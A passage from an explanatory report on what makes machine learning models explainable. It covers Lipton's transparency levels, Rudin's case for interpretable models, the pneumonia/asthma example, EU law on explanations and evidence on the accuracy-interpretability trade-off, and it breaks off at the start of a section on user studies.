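# What makes a machine learning model explainable: criteria, classifications and the role of disentangled representations

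## What is there to explain in a trained model?

Explainable artificial intelligence, also known as interpretable machine learning, studies how people can understand computer models that make predictions and decisions. This was already a concern in the early 1970s, when MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most modern models have no such rules, because a computer derives their workings from data. Work on explaining them has grown quickly since about 2015, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. In one of the chapter's examples, a model for detecting whales in sound recordings relied on artefacts in the audio files instead of the sounds, and the fault did not show in its test scores.

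Researchers disagree about what counts as understanding a trained model. Some call a model explainable only if a person can work through its computation. Others accept an accurate and understandable account of what the model does, even if a separate method produces that account afterwards. Still others ask whether each of the model's internal variables matches a property of the world that people can name. The dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what a trained model contains.

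### Parameters, layers and activations

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x). The symbol θ stands for the parameters, which are numbers that a procedure called training sets on the basis of past data. A small example is a formula for the price of a flat:

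price = θ₀ + θ₁ × area + θ₂ × age

Training finds the three values that minimise the squared errors on past sales, and these values then stay fixed. Anyone can interpret them, because θ₁ is the amount that one more square metre adds to the estimate and θ₂ is the change for each year of the building's age.

A neural network is also a function with parameters, but it works in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function σ, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving out some details, the first two layers compute

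h₁ = σ(W₁x) and h₂ = σ(W₂h₁)

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, called weights. The numbers in h₁ and h₂ are the layers' activations. Once training is over, the weights are the same for every input, while the activations change from one input to the next. Much of the difficulty comes from σ. Without it the whole chain would collapse into a single weighted sum, and a person could read the network in the same way as the price formula, only with more terms.

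The activations of an inner layer are variables that the model computes from the input. Together they form a latent representation of that input. "Latent" here means hidden, because these variables are neither the model's input nor its output.

### The scale of the problem

Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, start from the axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones, such as Newton's laws, only in size, though that difference is very large. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a family of networks trained on 1.28 million images to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each block of layers in a ResNet computes a correction F(x) and adds it to the block's input x, giving F(x) + x. This design gave ResNet its name and made very deep networks much easier to train.

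In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report that ResNet has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. The exact figures depend on the version. The deepest version that He and colleagues trained on ImageNet has 152 layers and needs 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. A person doing one step per second without stopping would take about 358 years to process one image.

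The parameters of the 152-layer ResNet are public. PyTorch's *resnet152*, the reference page for a freely available copy, gives their number as 60,192,808 and the file size as about 230 megabytes. Gilpin and colleagues point out that revealing all the operations and parameters of a network always gives a "perfectly complete" explanation of it. They contrast completeness, meaning accuracy about what the system does, with interpretability, which requires a description simple enough for a person to follow, in terms meaningful to that person. A printout of every weight would describe ResNet completely, but no one could understand the network from it. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for the 152-layer design, produced by different training recipes. The network's top prediction is right for 78.3% of ImageNet test images with one set and 82.3% with the other. Comparing the two sets number by number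 would show that they differ almost everywhere, but not what the more accurate network does differently.

Gilpin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. An explanation of *processing* shows why a particular input led to a particular output, much as a programmer might trace the steps of a running program. An explanation of *representation* describes what information the network holds, which is closer to an account of the program's data structures.

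The last layer of ResNet shows why representation matters. The deeper versions take in a photograph as 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) and reduce it, layer by layer, to a latent representation of 2,048 numbers. The last layer then computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of those 2,048 numbers, which is the same form as the price formula. For a picture of a great white shark, a person could list the terms that contributed most to the winning score. But while the terms in the price formula are area and age, these are identified only by number, such as variable 731. If one of them stood for "has a dorsal fin", the last step would be easy to read. Training does not require this, since it rewards only the right category.

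The representation holds a good deal of information beyond the 1,000 categories. Gilpin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Razavian fed the output of an inner layer of an image classifier to a simple model with a different task, such as telling bird species apart. The combination beat the best specialised systems of the time. However, such an experiment does not show whether any single variable corresponds to a property that a person would recognise.

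### A world with five properties

Checking what a variable stands for requires a list of the properties that it might stand for. Nobody has such a list for a photograph of a shark, whose appearance depends on the animal, the water, the light, the lens and much else. Researchers therefore often turn to artificial images. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, released a collection of small black-and-white pictures, 64 pixels on each side, in which a program drew one white shape on a black background. Five properties vary:

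| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Shape | 3 (square, ellipse, heart) |
| Size | 6 |
| Rotation | 40 |
| Horizontal position | 32 |
| Vertical position | 32 |

Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The makers also list colour as a sixth property, but it is always white. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers are enough to draw it, and the collection records them with the image. A researcher can train a network on the pixels alone and then compare its latent representation with the true values. Matthey and colleagues made the collection to test in this way whether a representation is disentangled, which roughly means that each of its variables carries information about at most one of the properties.

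A generative factor is a property that helped to produce the data, such as the size of the shape. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "heart-shaped". In dSprites the two are nearly the same, and the literature uses both terms for the same five properties. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) calls them generative factors, while *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) calls them concepts.

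The generative factors of an image can differ from the properties a person sees in it, even in dSprites. The program that drew the dataset used a definite angle for every square, so rotation is a generative factor. But a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a viewer cannot tell one at 10 degrees from one at 100. The gap is wider with photographs. The camera's exposure time helped to produce the picture, but few viewers could name it. Conversely, a viewer may see at once that a scene is "cosy", although no single cause made it so.

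### Black boxes and kinds of explanation

Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow its workings. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons: the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. ResNet is so complex that it remains a black box even though anyone can download it. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. If the COMPAS formula is simple, publishing it would be enough to let people follow it.

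Whether a model is a black box also depends on who is examining it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes the developer who cannot follow the computation, the domain expert who does not know what scientific idea, if any, lies behind it, and the lay user who has no everyday understanding of it. For example, a statistician can understand the price formula for flats, but the person selling the flat may not.

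There are two broad ways to deal with opacity. An ante-hoc approach builds a model that people can understand from the start, such as a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions. A post-hoc approach applies an explanation method to a finished model. One such method shuffles the values of a single input, such as applicants' incomes in a credit model, and measures how much the model's errors grow. A large increase means that the model's accuracy depends on income. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, so it works on either sort of black box.

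Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, for example that a loan application failed because the applicant's debts were too high. A global explanation concerns the whole model, for example that higher debts lower the score and that income matters more than age. A decision tree can provide both, since one applicant's path explains one decision and the full tree explains all of them. Post-hoc global methods usually give a weaker explanation. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes them as showing how inputs affect predictions on average. Averages can mislead, because an input that raises half of the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero.

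The boundary between ante-hoc and post-hoc is not sharp either. Linear regression, the method behind the price formula, is a standard example of a model that people can understand by design. Yet *Methods Overview* notes that multiplying each input by its parameter, and subtracting the average of that product over the data, gives the Shapley values of the prediction. A Shapley value is the share of the prediction credited to an input, and most people would classify computing it as a post-hoc method. Classification schemes for explanations rely on these same distinctions, so they have the same problem.

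### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) reviews the literature and finds three positions on how the field's two central terms relate to each other, but reports that "no consensus has emerged".

Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model generally has to be interpretable before it can be explainable. In their account, interpretability concerns a model's structure, specifically whether a person can understand or approximate how it gets from input to output. Explainability means connecting what that person finds to existing knowledge of the subject. A physicist may be able to inspect the patterns that a layer of an image network responds to, yet be unable to relate them to anything in physics. Such a model is interpretable to some degree but not explainable.

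Gilpin and colleagues conclude that explainable models are interpretable by default, but interpretable models are not always explainable. An understandable description may be too simple to be true, so they require an explainable model to also be complete, able to answer relevant questions and open to audit.

Zhong presents this second position as a reversal of the first, which is misleading for these two papers. If explainability requires interpretability, then every explainable model is interpretable, so the two papers agree on that point. They differ over what each word covers. Suppose a bank hands over a decision tree with three questions but has replaced the names of the inputs with codes such as V1 and V2. Gambhir and colleagues could call the tree interpretable, since its structure is plain, but not explainable until someone connects the codes to knowledge about borrowers. By Gilpin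 and colleagues' definition, the tree is not even interpretable to a reader who does not know the codes, because interpretability requires a meaningful vocabulary.

The third position treats the words as synonyms. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, writes "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'" and defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He reserves "explanation" for one way of reaching that understanding, explicitly explaining the decision to a person. *Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, follows Miller in using the two words interchangeably.

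Some authors fit none of these positions. Rudin calls a model interpretable when its design makes it understandable, and uses "explainable" for black boxes that come with a post-hoc account, so for her the words describe rival approaches. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) makes a similar split, using interpretability for a model's internal mechanics and explainability for an after-the-fact reason for one output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of models that analyse tissue images, warns that the distinctions matter when a clinical or regulatory reviewer asks what a claim about a model means.

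Like Miller, this report uses the two words interchangeably, except when discussing an author who separates them. Both mean how far people can understand a model. Little is lost this way, because most of the differences that authors have tried to express with these words have clearer names, such as ante-hoc and post-hoc.

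## What do people want from an explanation?

Researchers disagree about criteria partly because they want explanations for different purposes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers gave diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models, and often did not define interpretability. An explanation that helps a doctor weigh a diagnosis may be useless to an engineer looking for faults in the same model.

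### When an explanation is needed

Many systems are used without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite postal code sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance. In their view, people don't need an explanation if bad results have no serious consequences, or if long study and practical use have shown that the system deserves trust. In other cases, the need for an explanation comes from incompleteness, which means that people cannot fully specify what they want from the system, so they can neither train a model for it nor test for it directly.

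Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can estimate how uncertain a missile's position is and include that in their calculations, but they can't do the same for a danger nobody has thought of. No one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want a "fair" model without being able to define fairness completely. A clinical system may be designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation can reveal such gaps because people can compare it with what they know but did not include in the model's objective.

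Lipton similarly traces the demand to a mismatch between the training objective and the real consequences of using a model. Training usually rewards only accurate predictions. An employer, for example, wants a hiring algorithm to find productive staff and to act ethically and legally, but cannot easily turn ethics and legality into numbers for the algorithm to maximise.

If this argument is right, the need for explanations should shrink as people learn to specify more of what they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers have formalised some notions of fairness and privacy and can study these without interpreting the model.

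### The pneumonia case

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows why it can matter that a model's objective leaves something out. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum like the price formula for flats. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

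Another method, less accurate than the networks, produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, however, asthmatics are at much higher risk. A hospital that relied on such a model might have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

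Testing on more patients from the same data would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so the asthma pattern helped predict their outcomes.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the pattern too, although they could not see it there. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive care, for example, the networks might have rated them as low-risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could find the weight responsible and change it.

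Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible model that people can still read. The model adds up separate contributions from 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs, and a doctor can view each single input's contribution as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. This was close to the performance of the original networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the first project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

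Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers. Insurers need to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, but doctors choosing a treatment need to know what would happen under different care.

### Lipton's five aims

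Lipton sorts the reasons for wanting interpretable models into five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He separately discusses which model properties might serve these aims, such as whether a person can step through the whole computation.

He classes the pneumonia case under transferability, the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. In this case, using the model would itself have changed the conditions. To foresee this, someone needs a global explanation of what the predictions depend on and must know how the new conditions will differ. Local explanations would have been less reliable for finding the problem, since an explanation of one patient's risk need not mention asthma if that patient does not have it. The explanation must also be faithful in detail, because a simplified imitation of the network could match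 it for nearly all patients and still leave out a pattern that affects only pregnant women.

People who want causality hope that a model will point to causes, as when an association between smoking and lung cancer suggests that smoking leads to cancer. A model trained to predict finds only associations, and an unobserved third factor may cause both variables. Scientists need to see the associations clearly so that they can test them by experiment. The readable pneumonia models showed the associations, but people who knew about intensive care had to work out why asthmatics had survived.

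Trust is harder to define. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, Lipton argues, good test results are enough and interpretability has no purpose. If it means feeling at ease, a reassuring story may produce it whether or not the story is true. He also considers trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on where a model makes its mistakes. Handing over control should not make results worse if the model tends to fail only on cases that people also get wrong. If it fails on cases that people find easy, supervision is still worthwhile. A breakdown of the model's errors would help people decide whether to hand over control better than most descriptions of how it works. In the pneumonia project, the readable rule helped by giving the team a good reason to trust the networks less.

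Informativeness requires the least access to the model. The aim is to give useful information to the person who will make the decision. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser names a conference without giving reasons, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. A diagnostic model could help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this revealed nothing about how the model works. A local, post-hoc explanation can therefore be enough.

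Accuracy offers little assurance that a model's decisions are fair or ethical. A model that predicts reoffending can be accurate and still discriminate by race. Lipton argues that for people to contest decisions, explanations must make claims that can be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change a decision when they are. The explanations must also be faithful to the model, because a false but soothing one would leave people without grounds for a challenge they ought to win.

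### How people explain things to each other

Research on everyday explanation adds requirements for the form an explanation should take. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) draws on philosophy and on Miller's review of the social sciences, and describes human explanations as contrastive, selective and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another, usually the one they expected. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank did not approve the loan, so facts that are also true of approved applicants do not answer the question. An event can have countless causes, so people select one or two that bear on the question and that the listener does not already know. Explaining is also a social exchange, in which speakers adapt to what their listeners know and listeners ask for clarification.

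Mittelstadt and colleagues found that most methods of the time did something else, namely fit a simple approximation to a complex model. They compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well because they know where it breaks down. A lay person who receives an approximation without its limits may be misled. For people affected by a decision, they see more promise in computing a contrast directly. One method looks for an altered input c that is as close as possible to the real input x and makes the model f give the desired output T:

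minimise d(c, x) subject to f(c) = T

Here d measures the distance between the two inputs. The answer has the form "if your data had been c, the result would have been T". It involves no approximation of the model, since anyone with access to the model can input c and check the result. But a single alternative may be irrelevant to what the person wanted to know.

Choosing which causes to mention also gives the explainer power. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a company could attribute a decision to a seemingly acceptable factor, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected characteristic. Miller's evidence concerns what people ask for and prefer, but an explanation they prefer may still leave them with a wrong idea of the model.

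### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank approves loans to applicants who score at least 600 points, and calculates

score = 500 + 60 × income − 4 × credit used + 10 × years at address

Income is in thousands of euros a month, and "credit used" is the percentage of an applicant's credit limit that she has borrowed. One applicant earns €3,000 a month, owes €4,000 on a limit of €10,000, and moved house two years ago. Her score is 500 + 180 − 160 + 20 = 540, and the bank refuses the loan.

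The applicant wants to know what she could do differently. If she used 25% of her credit instead of 40%, she would score exactly 600. An income of €4,000 would have the same effect, but she probably cannot arrange that.

The developer wants to know whether the score will keep predicting repayment. Our applicant can reach 25% without repaying anything, by getting her limit raised to €16,000. Lipton describes this weakness in real credit scores and notes that scoring companies offer guides to improving one's rating. Raising the limit helps the applicant but could make the score less reliable, so the developer needs to find out how many people could do the same and whether they repay their loans.

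A regulator may want to know whether the formula discriminates. It gives ten points for each year at the same address, which counts against people who have moved recently, and they may more often be young or immigrants. The answer depends on who applies, so the regulator needs refusal and repayment rates for different groups as well as the formula.

All three people could work through this model by hand, so its complexity doesn't explain why their questions differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect explanation needs to vary in other ways too, including with how much time people have. A doctor at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist can spend days on one. Some theorists therefore include the audience when they define the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats different information needs as distinct technical problems, and *The Standard Interpretable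 Model* (2026) defines interpretability relative to the entity that has to understand the model.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave her an explanation that was easy to follow but did not fit the refusal. It said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

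An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the company should disclose its formula and the values it had assigned to her. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand the decision and contest it. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For the loan applicant, that might be the statement about using 25% of her credit. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

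Under this judgment, an explanation must be an accurate and understandable account of one decision. A post-hoc method can provide this if its account is faithful. The person receiving the explanation does not have to be able to work through the model's computation, and even being given all of it may not meet the criterion.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It doesn't specify whether these professional users should get that understanding from the model itself or from a separate explanation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August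 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that made it. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when an official makes the final decision based on the system's output. It again implies an understandable account of a single case, and the account can be selective because it only has to cover the "main elements". The amending law did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Its practical effect is uncertain because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Systems already in use by then generally come under the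 Act's high-risk regime only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that leaves an old scoring model unchanged may therefore not have to give the applicant an explanation under Article 86, but the GDPR still entitles her to one if the refusal was fully automated.

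## Is a model explainable when a person can work through it?

European law lets a company explain a decision without giving the applicant a model she could run herself. Many researchers set a stricter standard and call a model explainable only if people can follow the model itself. Lipton calls this property transparency and looks for it in the whole model, its parts, and its training procedure.

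### Lipton's levels of transparency

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The bank's scoring formula is simulatable, since a clerk can work out a score with three multiplications. ResNet is not, because its calculations would take a person centuries. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he expects people's cut-offs to differ by a few orders of magnitude at most, because human capacities are so limited.

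*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might stand for the strength of an association. A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues adds up 56 contributions, too many to keep in mind at once, but a doctor can look at the graph of age's contribution by itself. Conversely, a person could work through a formula whose inputs had only code names, but Lipton notes that decomposability rules out models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs.

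*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear regression, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning lacks this transparency because no one can guarantee in advance that its training methods will work on a new problem. A proof about training reveals little about individual predictions, since the proof for linear regression holds whether the formula has three terms or thousands. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

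Researchers sometimes change the meaning of Lipton's terms when they borrow them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and sorted the methods by Lipton's levels. They classed decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. They put k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the stored cases most similar to the new one, under algorithmic transparency because people can scrutinise its steps from input to output. But those are steps of prediction, while Lipton was writing about training. By the looser standard, a published ResNet would seem to qualify too, since anyone can inspect its arithmetic.

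### Size and running time

Working out one prediction can take far less effort than understanding the whole model. In a full decision tree of depth 10, the first comparison splits the cases into two branches, each branch has its own second comparison, and so on. The tree therefore contains

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

comparisons, but any one case follows a single path and meets only 10 of them. An extra level adds one step to the path and roughly doubles the tree. At depth 20 there are more than a million comparisons, and a person could still get a prediction in a few minutes.

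| Model | Size of the whole model | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule with 5 features | 5 weights | 5 multiplications |
| Full decision tree of depth 10 | 1,023 comparisons | 10 comparisons |
| Linear model with 1,000 features | 1,000 weights | 1,000 multiplications |
| Neural network with 3 inputs and one inner layer of 2 variables | 8 weights | 8 multiplications |

Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on a model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. The scoring rule is simulatable in both senses. The tree is simulatable only in the second, because an applicant could trace her own path through it but no one could survey all 1,023 comparisons to see how it treats people in general. The large linear model is hard to simulate in either sense, and a single prediction would take almost three hours at ten seconds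 per multiplication. The tiny neural network is easy to run by hand, although its two inner variables may not mean anything to the person running it.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. A claim that decision trees are interpretable therefore needs to specify the size of the tree.

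Many researchers use sparsity as the criterion, which means keeping the number of inputs, terms or nodes small. Rudin considers sparsity a useful measure for most tabular data because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, though she does not consider it useful in every domain. Limits used in practice can be looser. Billa and colleagues capped their decision trees at a depth of six, which still allows up to 63 comparisons in a tree.

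Their results show that the drawbacks of sparsity vary. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes weights towards zero, used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression without a significant loss of accuracy. A method that searches for the best small tree produced much sparser trees than the standard method and was only slightly less accurate, but it took about a hundred times as long to train. In other cases, simpler models were less accurate. Adding powers and products of the inputs to a linear model improved its predictions of numerical quantities, but including all the squares and pairwise products turns ten inputs into 65 terms.

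### When a readable weight misleads

Even a very small model can mislead someone who reads its weights. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators such as old age. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people have the following rates of flu:

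| Group | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 2% of 200 people | 4% of 800 people |
| Older | 10% of 800 people | 12% of 200 people |

Vaccination goes with a lower risk in both age groups. But most vaccinated people are older, so 8.4% of all vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 5.6% of the unvaccinated. A linear model that leaves out age gives

risk = 5.6 + 2.8 × vaccinated

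in percentage points, where "vaccinated" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Adding age gives

risk = 4 − 2 × vaccinated + 8 × older

A person can work through either formula in seconds, and neither contains a mistake. The weight of +2.8 correctly describes how the two groups differ in this population, and is misleading only to people who take it for the effect of the vaccine. The weight of −2 describes the difference between people of the same age group, and it might change again if the model also included immunodeficiency.

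A weight describes an input's association with the outcome given the other inputs in the model, so nobody can fully interpret it on its own. This is a problem for decomposability, because each part of a model may have an intuitive meaning and that intuition may be wrong.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, and stop trying to explain black boxes. She does not think interpretability can have a single definition, but writes that designers usually constrain an interpretable model's form so that it is useful to someone or fits what is known about the subject. They might require, for instance, that a predicted risk never falls when a certain input rises.

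Rudin uses "explanation" of a black box to mean a separate model that imitates it. Other authors call this a surrogate model. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misrepresents it in the other 10% of cases, and users may not know which cases those are.

Matching a model's predictions isn't enough either, because the imitation may rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the results of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest. The linear model used race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a linear imitation could use race even if COMPAS does not.

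Rudin also sees practical dangers in complicated models. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but she suspects many do not know this. The tool also needs more than 130 items about each person. If staff got each item wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error.

Rudin's alternative is a short list of rules that the CORELS algorithm found in the data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can apply the list in seconds and see that it does not consider the current crime. The list can still be unfair, since it treats young men differently from young women, but people can see that and argue about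 it.

Rudin gives good reasons to distrust explanations that try to imitate a whole model. Her argument is weaker against a statement such as "with 25% credit use, your score would have been 600", which does not rely on an imitation. An explanation can also leave things out without being false. Her argument therefore does not show that every explanation made after training must be wrong.

### Does transparency cost accuracy?

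Using interpretable models for important decisions could do harm if they made more mistakes than other models, but Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she believes designers can make even deep vision models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

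Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting errors in the data and training again, and their most accurate models were sparse. She argues that interpretability increases accuracy in such work, and that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses this benefit.

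The opposing view is common. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), states that more explainable models are generally less accurate. Gambhir and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They regard lower expressivity, meaning a narrower range of functions that a model can represent, as a fundamental drawback of interpretable design. For example, a straight-line formula cannot represent a curve, while a neural network can approximate both lines and curves. However, lower expressivity reduces accuracy only if the simpler model cannot represent the real pattern and there is enough data to learn a better model. Rudin's view can therefore hold for many tables of records even if interpretable models are less expressive in general.

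Comparisons on real data give mixed evidence on whether interpretable models predict less accurately. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models, the family that includes the pneumonia model, with seven commonly used machine learning models. After 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Much older work by Hand, described in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), found that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of potentially very complex ones, though whether the remaining gap matters depends on how the model is used.

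Recent black boxes have raised the bar. Tabular foundation models are large networks that train on many tables in advance. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as examples and predict the missing labels without further training. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Depth*, ranked 37 methods, including several such models, on the 51 datasets of a public benchmark. They used Elo ratings, a system in which the gap d between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated method will win:

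chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The best foundation model, TabFM, had a rating of 1,883, while a linear model with tuned settings had 997. The 886-point gap implies that TabFM would give better predictions than the linear model about 99.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that plain linear models now lose to the best black boxes on such data, but it leaves much of Rudin's claim untested. Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much. The 37 methods did not include the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that was the most accurate interpretable method in tests by Billa and colleagues. The benchmark also uses fixed datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *TabArena*, note that they did not construct new features from the data and that doing so could change the ranking. The New York team got its best results through this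 kind of work.

Studies of particular fields have found smaller or less consistent differences between interpretable and opaque models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models had a limited advantage in accuracy over interpretable models. It also reports a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In the case studies of *Transparent AI* (2025), interpretable models occasionally did worse than black boxes at detecting fraud and predicting clinical risk.

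Some researchers try to avoid the choice by making only part of a black box readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives a foundation model a new last step that computes each prediction as a weighted average of the training labels. Anyone can look up how much each training case counted. The modified model's accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original's. But a network still produces the representations that determine the weights, so a person can follow the averaging without knowing why the model treated two cases as similar. Concentrating the weights on fewer cases would make them easier to inspect, but this involves a trade-off with accuracy.

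Any such comparison also needs a way to decide which models are interpretable. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious and reports the argument that it seldom appears in practice, in large part because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. Kruschel and colleagues' criteria ranked decision trees low, which Billa and colleagues found counterintuitive. *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from the University of Magdeburg (OVGU), summarises research that took users' views into account and found three fairly distinct groups of algorithms rather than a smooth decline in explainability as performance rises.

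### Do people use transparent models better?

Supporters of transparent models expect them to help people make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with the help of a linear model.

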